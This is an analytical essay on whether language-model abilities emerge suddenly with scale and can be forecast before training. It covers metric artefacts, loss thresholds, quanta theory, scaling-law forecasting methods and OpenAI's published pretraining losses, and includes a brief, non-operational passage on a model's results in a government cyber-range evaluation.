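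Real steps are neither equal nor independent. A model may correct its own mistakes, which makes long tasks easier than the table indicates. It may also misread the problem at the start and get every later step wrong.

Even so, the table can mislead about compute. Raising success per step from 0.90 to 0.99 means eliminating nine-tenths of the errors, and ten times the compute may not do that. By Hoffmann's formula it removes only 30% of the reducible loss. Suppose that the loss on each step, the negative logarithm of its chance of success, falls at the same rate. The chance of finishing the task then rises as follows:

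| Before | After ten times the compute |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 8% | 17% |
| 61% | 70% |

The largest possible gain is 13 points, from 30% to 44% after rounding. It is the same for any number of steps, because the total loss on the task, −ln(success rate), falls by 30% if the loss on every step does. A longer task moves the steep part of the curve to a higher level of compute without making it steeper. With Besiroglu's figure of a 34% reduction, the largest possible gain is 15 points.

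So the multiplication of errors across a task's steps can't by itself take a model from failure to reliable success within one tenfold increase in compute. Errors on those steps must also fall much faster than the average loss. Schaeffer's argument allows this, because it requires the error per token to fall smoothly but doesn't limit how fast.

### Does it matter if the metric is to blame?

A common reply to Schaeffer is that people care about exactly the metrics that jump. Wei gives the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and giving partial credit for 37 would do little to test whether the model can add. Similarly, a program that improves from completing a 50-step job once in 200 attempts to three times in five goes from being useless to most users to something that may replace somebody's work, even if the underlying error rate fell smoothly.

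This reply is right, but it is about a practical threshold rather than a jump in capability as compute grows. If the underlying progress is smooth, a developer who measured it could predict when a model would reach the threshold. Wei answers that a smooth substitute for the score matters only if it allows such a prediction, and at the time of writing he had seen no substantial evidence that it did. He notes that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models with at most a thousandth of its compute, while other behaviour was unpredictable even from models with half its compute.

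Gwern Branwen, an essayist who wrote early and often about scaling, makes the same point more forcefully. He argues that researchers chose accuracy as a metric before they knew how it would scale, while critics picked edit distance after seeing the jump they wanted to explain. That is a fair complaint about any one substitute metric, but partial credit is not an unusual idea, and Schaeffer's formula correctly predicted how accuracy would fall as answers got longer.

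Windows on Theory adds that, in practice, predicting success on a long task from its parts requires knowing what the parts are, and often nobody knows until someone has solved the task. A developer might therefore predict a new model's loss precisely and still not know which tasks it will solve that a model trained with a tenth of the compute could not.

### Thresholds in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues challenged Schaeffer more directly in their 2024 paper, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted scores on 12 tests against pretraining loss instead of compute. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer did as well as a large one trained more briefly if their losses were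 equal.

On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese set of exam questions called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The multiple-choice format can't fully explain the delay, because RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, improved from the start. Du's team thinks the difference is difficulty, since RACE supplies the passage containing the answer and MMLU does not.

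They then repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval with continuous metrics. Like accuracy, the average probability of the correct option stayed flat while the loss was above 2.2 nats and rose once it fell below that. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this isn't evidence of knowledge. On questions with four options, a model that always puts 100% on option A scores 1.5, and one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The score halves even though neither does better than chance. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence of knowledge, and the models reached that only once the loss had fallen to about 2.2. Du and colleagues think the same mistake affects Schaeffer's LaMDA results, in which, by their reading, only the largest model beats a uniform guess.

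This is good evidence that the metric doesn't explain everything. It is weaker evidence of a leap, because the curve bends at a loss of 2.2 nats and scores then climb gradually as loss falls further. Du's team also didn't try continuous metrics on the mathematics problems, where a single wrong step spoils the answer and Schaeffer's explanation would apply most naturally. The 2.2 figure, like any loss value, doesn't carry over to another developer's data. Du and colleagues also warn that larger models may have no further tipping points.

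A bend in the curve of performance against loss can still surprise a developer, because no score on the task, continuous or not, helps predict the bend before the loss reaches it.

### A smooth curve made of sudden gains

The loss shows no such bends. In a 2021 debate about forecasting, Gwern suggested that the loss curve is the sum of hundreds or thousands of S-shaped curves, one for each thing a model can learn. Each is flat, then steep, then flat again, but they turn steep at different scales, so their sum falls smoothly. On this view, a straight line on a graph of loss is compatible with any number of sudden gains and doesn't show which gain comes next.

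Michaud and colleagues turned a similar idea into mathematics. They assume that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a given piece or lacks it. Some pieces are useful far more often than others. If the k-th most common one helps with a share of the text proportional to

k^(−(α + 1))

and models learn the common ones first, then the reducible loss of a model that has learned n of them is proportional to

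n^(−α)

This is a power law like the ones researchers observe. If each piece takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, and α is the exponent Hoffmann et al. measured as 0.34.

A run at 10^27 FLOP has ten times the compute of its predecessor, which allows about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the text. Under the formula, the larger model would learn 3.2 times as many pieces if parameters are the limit. If text is the limit, it would learn about 2.4 times as many, because rare pieces need more text before enough examples turn up. Either way, more than half of the pieces it learned would be new, but the loss would fall by only 1 or 2% because those pieces are rare. If parameters are the limit, the rarest piece the larger model learned would appear about a fifth as often as the rarest one the smaller model learned.

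If a task needs ten pieces and a model has nine, the model may fail every time. Learning the tenth, even if it is rare, could take the model from failure to success at once. The 13-point limit doesn't apply here, because the errors on one kind of step disappear while the average loss barely changes.

The theory fit the puzzle experiment, where each puzzle had its own sudden drop in error and the average over all 500 followed a power law. Michaud's team then examined the Pythia models, a set of open models of different sizes, on about 10 million tokens of ordinary text. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. The team suggests that most predictions draw on many pieces of knowledge at once, which would make the gains gradual. That is possible, but the gains would also be gradual if knowledge didn't come in pieces at all.

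The theory also predicts that if the exponent for model size is α, the exponent for data is α/(α + 1), which here is 0.25. Hoffmann's measured value of 0.28 is close to this, but Besiroglu's refit gives 0.37.

Tracking a single model through training gives better evidence for hidden jumps. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the changes in loss by the directions in which the parameters moved, then grouped examples whose loss changed in the same way. Within these groups they found sudden improvements in both arithmetic and ordinary English that the average had concealed, and concluded that such breakthroughs happen often throughout training. But when a model learns something during training is a separate question from what size of model can learn it. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) adds that a jump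 on a task can't show whether the model acquired one reusable skill or several partial ones together.

Gwern's account is therefore plausible and partly confirmed. It explains how a model could gain an ability suddenly while its loss falls smoothly, but not how often an important ability will depend on one piece that the model learns late in training.

### A hard case: chained software exploits

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was far better than earlier models at breaking into computer systems. An attacker usually needs more than one flaw, such as one that lets him run his own code on a machine and another that gives that code an administrator's rights. Patel argues in *What I learned this week* that earlier models could find individual flaws, while Mythos could join five of them into a working attack. If there was a discontinuity, he thinks it came from how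 flaws combine into attacks, not from a leap in intelligence.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built a suitable test, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

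These numbers allow a rough check of Patel's explanation. Assume that every step has the same chance of success and that an attempt ends at the first failure:

| Model | Average steps completed | Implied failure rate per step | Predicted share of full captures | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 4.7% | 22% | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 2.4% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

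Ten attempts are too few to distinguish 30% from 46%, and a later version of Mythos succeeded in six of ten. Opus 4.6 did somewhat worse than predicted, perhaps because a few steps are much harder than the rest. Overall, though, a moderate gain in reliability accounts for most of the difference between a model that never captured the network and one that sometimes did. This is consistent with Patel's explanation, at least for the shape of the change.

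The failure rate per step fell by half, which is a large improvement. If the rate falls by 30% with each tenfold increase in compute, halving it would take roughly 80 times as much compute. Anthropic may have achieved the reduction with a larger base model, more training on long tasks, or both, and we can't tell which from the step counts. The step counts also depend on how many tokens AISI allows for each attempt.

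Whether Mythos Preview counts as a step change depends on which of the four meanings is used. It crossed a practical threshold, since no model had captured the whole network before. It was probably also a jump over time. OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* quotes AISI calling it "a step up" in a field that was already improving fast, and The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 lie far off AISI's earlier trend. It was hardly a surprising kind of ability, because AISI had built the simulation to measure it. It is unknown whether capability jumped with compute, because Anthropic hasn't published how much compute it used.

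### A test for a claim at 10^27 FLOP

A developer that attributes a jump in capability at 10^27 FLOP to compute should first compare the model with smaller ones that have the same data mixture, the same post-training and the same tools and token budget. It should test several smaller models, preferably including one or two between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, because a jump and a steep slope look the same with only two points. It should also retest the 10^26 model with whatever prompts and tools worked on the new one. If the old model can then do the task, the extra compute didn't create the ability.

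The developer should name the tasks and write down its forecasts before the run ends. With 200 benchmarks and a 1% chance of a false jump on each, two false jumps will appear by chance on average.

A step change must also be larger than the gain expected from the extra compute. Gains can be measured with −ln(success rate), which is the total loss on a task and so gives a common scale for tasks of any length. If it falls by about 30%, as it does when success rises from 8% to 17%, the extra compute has had only its expected effect. A rise from 8% to 60% is a fall of 80%, far outside that trend. If the developer's smaller models have shown falls of more than 30% per tenfold increase in compute on that task, the gain should be compared with their rate instead.

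If a smaller model scored zero, a longer test is needed to judge whether a larger model's score is a jump. About 600 attempts without a success are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the smaller model's true success rate is below 0.5%. The ordinary trend would raise that to 2.5% at most, so a score of 20% at 10^27 FLOP would be strong evidence of a jump. After only 20 failed attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, which the trend alone would raise to 25%.

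The gain should also appear on a measure that gives partial credit, compared with the score expected from guessing. If the partial-credit score keeps rising along its earlier trend while the rate of full success jumps, the model has crossed a practical threshold. That may matter just as much to its users, or to the people whose networks it can attack, but it is a different claim from a step change, and the developer should have specified the threshold in advance.

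## Whether abilities can be forecast before a model is trained

To call a new model's performance a step change, a developer needs a forecast to compare it with. If smaller models already beat guessing on a test, the developer can often forecast the score at ten times the compute to within a few percentage points. A method from November 2026 does nearly as well on some tests that the smaller models almost always fail. But these methods all start from a particular test, so they can't show which abilities the developer should be testing for.

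### From compute to a score in two steps

The usual method first uses a scaling law to forecast the large model's loss. The developer then plots existing models' test scores against their losses, fits a curve, and reads off the score at the forecast loss. Forecasting the loss first helps because it falls smoothly even while the score barely moves. The curve is usually S-shaped, since a score can't fall far below what guessing would get or rise above 100%.

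Meta used a version of this method to forecast Llama 3's score on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. It used the loss on the correct answers instead of the general loss. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP. Meta fitted a straight line to their loss on the answers as compute grew and extended it to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times the compute of the largest of those runs. The forecast was only slightly below Llama 3's actual score.

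Meta also used its older Llama 2 models to fit the curve from loss to score. The largest of them used about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, so this part of the forecast had to extrapolate only about 45-fold in compute. A developer planning a run of 10^27 FLOP has a similar advantage if it has already trained models near 10^26 FLOP.

Errors in the loss forecast carry over into the forecast of the score. The best public check on loss forecasts comes from Delphi, a series of open models that the Marin project trained with one recipe at budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. Marin registered its forecast for the largest run in advance, using 300 times less compute than the run, and came within 0.2% of the final loss, according to the page for one of the models, Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*. *Meta Models* (2026) compared methods on the seven largest Delphi runs and found that Marin's forecast was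 off by 0.018 nats on average, while an ordinary fit of Hoffmann's formula was off by 0.149. The error from the ordinary fit is at least five times the total drop in loss that the published laws predict from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, though that step is a much shorter extrapolation.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known forecasts of this kind are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code without using any results from the run. It fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and GPT-4's final loss fell on the fitted curve.

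OpenAI also forecast scores on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. Here it skipped the loss and went straight from compute to the share of attempts that pass:

−average of ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

C is compute, and α and k are positive constants from the fit. The left side is the same −ln(success rate) that measures the total loss on a task, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by a fixed fraction. Suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP passes a problem 20% of the time, and one trained with 10^26 passes it 40% of the time. Then −ln(pass rate) has fallen by 43%, from 1.61 to 0.92. Another 43% fall takes it to 0.52 at 10^27, a pass rate of 59%.

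This forecast used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The formula uses the logarithm of the success rate, which is undefined at zero, so it only works for problems that every model solves at least once, given enough attempts. It therefore couldn't cover problems that only the large model could solve, which is where a new ability would show.

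OpenAI conceded that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict" and gave the example of a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which the model reads about a bet and has to decide whether it was worth taking. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, every good bet in the worked examples wins and every bad bet loses, so the outcome seems to give the answer. In the question itself, a good bet loses or a bad one wins, and the model has to judge by the odds. Among earlier models, the larger ones did worse. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a forecast that extended the earlier scores would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

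### Using models that already exist

Few researchers can afford to train a series of models for every question, so Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used published models instead. This is difficult because developers differ in how much ability they get from a given amount of compute, so models from different families don't lie on a single curve of score against FLOP.

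Their solution was to replace compute with a measure of general ability. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. A single weighted average of the scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three such averages for about 97%. Within a family, the main average rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. A score on a harder task then follows

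score = σ(β · S + α)

where S holds a model's three averages, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and β and α come from the fit.

To test the formula, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to 47 weaker models, none trained with more than 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. They chose four tasks that Wei's team had listed as emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. For the arithmetic tasks they cut the compute limit to a quarter, because too many of the weaker models were already nearly perfect. Scores on all four tasks followed smooth curves, and the team could often predict where a curve would rise by using models that did only slightly better than guessing. Predictions from compute alone were much worse. The method also predicted GPT-4's scores from those of weaker models on two collections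 of agent tasks, which require many actions in a row. The team published its formulas in May 2024, and they held up on newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1.

These predictions are of limited use for planning a training run, because the averages for GPT-4 came from GPT-4's own scores on the easier tests. Ruan's team showed that scores on easy tasks predict scores on hard ones. To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, a developer must first extrapolate the averages from compute within its own model family, which reintroduces the error of extrapolating from small models. The averages also stop distinguishing models once the models answer nearly every easy question correctly, so a frontier developer would need to build the averages from harder tests.

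### Tasks that leave the curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. The other 28 departed from this pattern in five ways. On some tasks the models got worse as the loss fell, and on others they improved and then got worse, or the reverse. Some scores were too noisy to extrapolate, some had no trend, and some stayed flat before rising steeply.

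The tasks are part of the problem, but Lourie and colleagues also found that apparently harmless choices by the researcher could change the trend, including the choice of text used to measure the loss. They compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on a conversational question-answering test. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when the loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed to improve sooner when it was measured on program code. OpenAI measures its published losses on its own program code, so those losses may be a poor guide to abilities that have little to do with programming.

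Whether a trend appears can also depend on how the test is set up and which models are compared. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell across one research group's models but followed a smooth curve across another's. The two groups' setups differed in several ways, including the number of answer options. On a test of yes-or-no questions, one set of models seemed to have no trend only because their losses were too close together.

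On a multiple-choice test, the correct option also has to beat every wrong one, so the developer must predict both its probability and how the remaining probability will be divided among the wrong options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this as the reason such scores are hard to forecast.

The 39% figure is probably too pessimistic for a large developer. Lourie's team counted a task as predictable only if its score was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. A task whose score rises in a steep S-shape does not count as predictable, even if another formula fits it well. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple used such a formula in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). It was the one OpenAI had applied to HumanEval, with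 an adjustment for guessing. They trained 130 models of up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times as large. Across 12 popular tests, the average error was 2.0 percentage points and the largest was 5.6, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

Krajewski and colleagues argue that predicting a score directly from compute is more accurate than predicting the loss first and then the score from the loss, because the errors of the two steps compound. Either approach can work when the extrapolation is short. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) built on Meta's method and predicted the test results of a model with eight times the compute of the largest one in its fit.

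A forecast error of two points is small enough to be useful. If a model's error rate fell only as fast as its reducible loss, ten times the compute could raise its score by up to about 13 points, so a developer could tell an ordinary gain from a jump of 30 points. But Krajewski's team excluded every model that scored within five points of guessing, because low scores are noisy. Their result therefore applies to abilities that smaller models already have to some degree.

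Forecasting also assumes that the training recipe stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when their losses match, even if they differ in size, design and vocabulary. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites an experiment in which models with nearly identical losses had substantially different test scores. The data will probably change between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, because the larger run needs more text.

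The same change in training data can affect small and large models very differently. When Meta ended the training of an 8-billion-parameter model on practice problems for GSM8K, the model's GSM8K score improved by 24%. The same treatment did almost nothing for the 405-billion-parameter model. A developer that tested the practice problems only on the small model would have greatly overestimated their benefit to the large one.

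Post-training adds to the uncertainty because it can shift scores substantially with no change in pretraining compute, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes. Developers therefore can't predict much about the finished product from a forecast fitted to base models unless they also know what post-training will add.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a simple formula to predict a model's later scores from its scores earlier in training. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, against 3.6 for S-shaped curves. Because it needs those earlier scores, it can help a developer decide whether to continue a run but not whether to start one.

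### Giving small models a hint

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, Stanford, 2026) studies the case that Krajewski's team left out, in which small models score almost zero. The researchers make the test easier by degrees. In one version, they show the small model the beginning of a worked solution. In another, they show it the whole solution with some of the words masked. In a third, a stronger "teacher" model that can see the solution influences each token that the small model writes.

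Small models start to score once they get enough help, and their scores rise smoothly with the size of the hint. Larger models need less help for the same score. The team therefore fits one formula to both quantities:

accuracy = σ(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃)

C is training compute and H is the size of the hint. The full formula also has a floor, to account for lucky guesses, and a ceiling. Because the two terms are added, a given hint has the same effect as a fixed number of tenfold increases in compute. Setting H to zero gives a forecast for a large model that gets no hint.

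Without hints, every Delphi model trained with less than 10^22 FLOP scores at most about 2% on GSM8K. When shown half the words of the solution, even a model trained with 9 × 10^18 FLOP scores above 7%. The table compares forecasts based on hints with forecasts from a standard S-shaped curve fitted to the same models' scores without hints. AIME is a mathematics competition.

| What the team forecast | Error without hints | Error with hints |
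|---|---|---|
| Delphi at 10^23 FLOP on GSM8K, from models up to 10^20 | 13 points | under 3 points |
| Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters on AIME, from the two smallest models | 88 points | 3 points |
| Median over all model families and tests in the main comparison | 21 points | 4.3 points |

The large Delphi model actually scored 25.9% on GSM8K. If errors fell by 30% with each tenfold increase in compute, as the reducible loss does under Hoffmann's formula, the score would rise from 2% at 10^21 FLOP to only about 15% at 10^23 FLOP. The model therefore improved faster than the average loss would suggest, but the hints still made this steep gain predictable.

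One reason for caution is that van Adrichem and colleagues built the GSM8K forecast on several training runs at most budgets, each from a different random starting point. With only the original run at each budget, the average error over nine such forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The teacher also has to use the same token list as the small models, and the forecasts were poor when the teachers came from the same family as the models being tested. Forecasts from masked or partial solutions need no teacher. Beyond a tenfold increase in compute, each kind missed by a wide margin, but in opposite directions, and their average did well.

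The choice of tests matters more, because the main comparison leaves out any test on which every model in a family scored zero. The team considered the right forecast there to be trivial, but a method can also fail by predicting an ability that never arrives, and a developer deciding whether to take precautions would want to know how often that happens. Delphi is also the only true series of models trained on one recipe for forecasting, and its largest run used a ten-thousandth of 10^27 FLOP.

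### Which abilities will appear

Researchers can forecast a model's GSM8K score because the benchmark already exists. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) distinguishes a model's general performance, which improves predictably with scale, from its specific abilities, which may not. The paper compares this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a single day. One of its examples is three-digit addition, where GPT-3 got 8% of sums right with 13 billion parameters and 80% with 175 billion.

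Researchers have since made progress with examples like this one. Better scoring reveals some of the hidden improvement in small models, Ruan's method predicts similar arithmetic tasks from weaker models, and hints extend forecasts to tests that small models fail. A developer that can name an ability and write a good test for it now has a reasonable chance of forecasting a rise in that ability.

Ganguli and colleagues also made a broader point, which none of this work addresses. A language model accepts any input, so a whole area of competence can stay unknown until somebody happens to ask for it. A company had adapted GPT-3 for AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, and players found they could get it to discuss any topic with the right inputs. Ganguli's team also chose an objectionable example, asking language models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. They thought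 nobody should use a language model for this, and a developer would have been unlikely to think of forecasting how well a model would do it.

Some researchers look inside the model for earlier signs of an ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) uses an internal precursor to predict when a model in training will develop induction heads, components that recognise a repeated sequence and copy what followed it the last time. It gives a margin of error and a false-alarm rate, and its method passed a blind test registered in advance. Most work in this area does not meet that standard. However, the forecast required knowing which ability to look for, and it could be made only after training had begun.

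Chance also limits how accurate a forecast can be. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared copies of the small Pythia models that differed only in their random starting point. At the smallest sizes, some copies learned to continue a repeated sequence and others never did. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten copies learned a task of this kind, but at different points in training. Larger models learned earlier on average, so chance may matter less at 10^27 FLOP for abilities that are easy to learn. If a model is barely large enough to learn an ability, a developer that trains its largest model only once can forecast only the probability that it will do so.

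The gap that Ganguli's team described has narrowed for known tests but remains open for unknown abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of research on the inner workings of models, still described nearly the same gap. It says that overall loss can be predicted before training, but that sudden transitions prevent the same kind of extrapolation for individual abilities.

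A developer can reduce the problem by writing many more tests, including tests for abilities that no current model has, and registering a forecast for each. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to register forecasts for a range of abilities before training large models, and hoped that others would too. Three years later, its chief scientist said that nobody could yet tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Hinted forecasts also need a verified solution to each problem to take the hint from, so they can't cover problems that no person or existing model can solve. Van Adrichem's team expects tests with verified solutions to become harder to write as models improve.

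## What models have been able to do as loss fell

OpenAI has already tried a step of roughly this size. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute by the usual account. Its loss was 4% lower, and its knowledge and reasoning were better, but it disappointed most people who tried it. By November 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen another 13%, and they were solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. Several tenfold increases in compute may together produce large gains even though one produced a modest gain. However, the later models also had far more reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has not published a comparison that separates its effect from that of the lower loss.

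### GPT-4.5

According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each whole-number step in OpenAI's naming up to GPT-4 meant about a hundred times as much pretraining compute. The half step to GPT-4.5 therefore suggests ten times GPT-4's compute, though outside estimates range from three times to almost thirty.

At the launch, OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, its standard model at the time, and with o3-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before answering:

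| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38% | 63% | 15% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 54% | 71% | 80% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9% | 37% | 87% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 31% | 38% | 61% |

By Hoffmann's formula, ten times the compute should add at most about 13 points to a success rate. Three of GPT-4.5's four gains over GPT-4o were larger: 24 points on factual questions, 18 on science and 27 on mathematics. Compute may not explain all of that, because the models differed in more than size, including in their post-training. Still, gains this large are hard to reconcile with GPT-4.5's reputation as a failure.

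GPT-4.5's reputation is easier to understand when the model is compared with o3-mini, which was far cheaper and did better on everything except recalling facts. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, thirty times the price of GPT-4o. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. In OpenAI's own tests, people preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's on everyday questions only 57% of the time.

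In April 2025, OpenAI told developers that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API in July. GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had kept increasing pretraining compute as it had between earlier GPT generations, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP.

Kaplan's reply to OpenAI in December 2026, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives losses of 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.876 for GPT-4.5, while their scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index (AECI) were 127 and 137. Anthropic's own best models improved by 13.6 points a year up to early 2026, so a ten-point gain is about nine months of progress at that rate. GPT-4.5 came out nine months after GPT-4o, so by this measure it was roughly on trend, and the extra compute did not put it ahead.

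### Why the 4% fall refutes nothing

GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's test was 0.913, so GPT-4.5 lowered it by 0.037 nats, or 4%. Kaplan's 2020 exponent predicts that ten times the compute would lower the loss by 11%, to 0.814. In the largest public test of the scaling law since GPT-4, the improvement appears to be little more than a third of the forecast.

The comparison depends on how much compute GPT-4.5 used. By Kaplan's exponent, the observed 4% fall in loss would take only 2.3 times the compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used three times, for which the exponent predicts a 5.4% fall, close to the observed one. The highest estimates are almost thirty times, for which it predicts 15%, much further from the observed fall. But Epoch AI's estimate seems to be based on GPT-4.5's benchmark scores, so it isn't an independent check. A model with disappointing scores would get a low estimate however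 much compute it used.

OpenAI also changed its token list between the two models, which can raise the loss per token without changing the model's ability. A list that was 7.7% more compact on OpenAI's code would explain the entire gap between 4% and 11%.

Kaplan's formula also leaves out the irreducible loss. An unreleased OpenAI model has reached a loss of 0.732, so the irreducible loss on this test must be lower than that. GPT-4 therefore had at least 0.18 nats of reducible loss, and GPT-4.5 removed at most 20% of it. Hoffmann's formula predicts a 30% reduction in reducible loss for ten times the compute and 16% for three times. Again, the result is poor if GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute and unremarkable if it used three times.

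OpenAI's training data had presumably also changed in the two years between the models, and the share of code in the data directly affects the loss on code. Because the compute, the token list, the floor and the data are all uncertain, we can't tell from a single measured fall in loss whether there was a shortfall or, if there was, which of them caused it.

### OpenAI's loss series

The essay in which Pachocki published OpenAI's losses covers 13 models. The table lists the models whose loss is known at least approximately, with the ability Pachocki associates with each level of loss.

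| Model | Released | Loss | Ability Pachocki names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 0.986 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.913 | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Close to GPT-4's | |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Close to GPT-4.5's | |
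| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | About 0.82 | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Unreleased model | | 0.732 | |

Pachocki also says that "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged once losses fell below 0.8. Of earlier models, he credits GPT-2 with writing coherent paragraphs and GPT-3 with learning a task from a few examples. The series excludes both because they were trained on too little code for their loss on code to measure their ability fairly.

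Pachocki's loss levels are less precise than their three decimal places suggest. GPT-5.5's loss was close to GPT-4.5's, far above 0.8, but its results on AISI's cyber tests were well above the earlier trend, according to The Decoder. A large part of OpenAI's advance in cybersecurity therefore came before the threshold. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 nats lower than GPT-4o's, but the model gained no ability that Pachocki names.

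He also chose the labels after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, replied that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Loss fell and abilities rose over the same four years, so anyone can pair them in hindsight, and the pairing would look much the same if reinforcement learning had produced most of the gains in ability.

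### Could the fall be an artefact?

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test set as a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, held out of training. Because the code is private, the training data is unlikely to include copies of it from the web.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, fits two straight lines to the loss series. Loss fell by 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 nats a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times.

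According to Mowshowitz, Ord suspects that this shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. A small test set makes each loss less certain. Suppose that the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2 nats and that the set has only 10,000 tokens. The standard error of the average is then 0.02 nats if the tokens are independent. An error of that size could hide the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 if each were measured on different code. But OpenAI measures every model on the same code, so a hard file raises all of their losses together and most of the error cancels. The fall from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra is 0.141 nats, which is seven times the standard error before any cancelling, so sampling noise can't have produced it.

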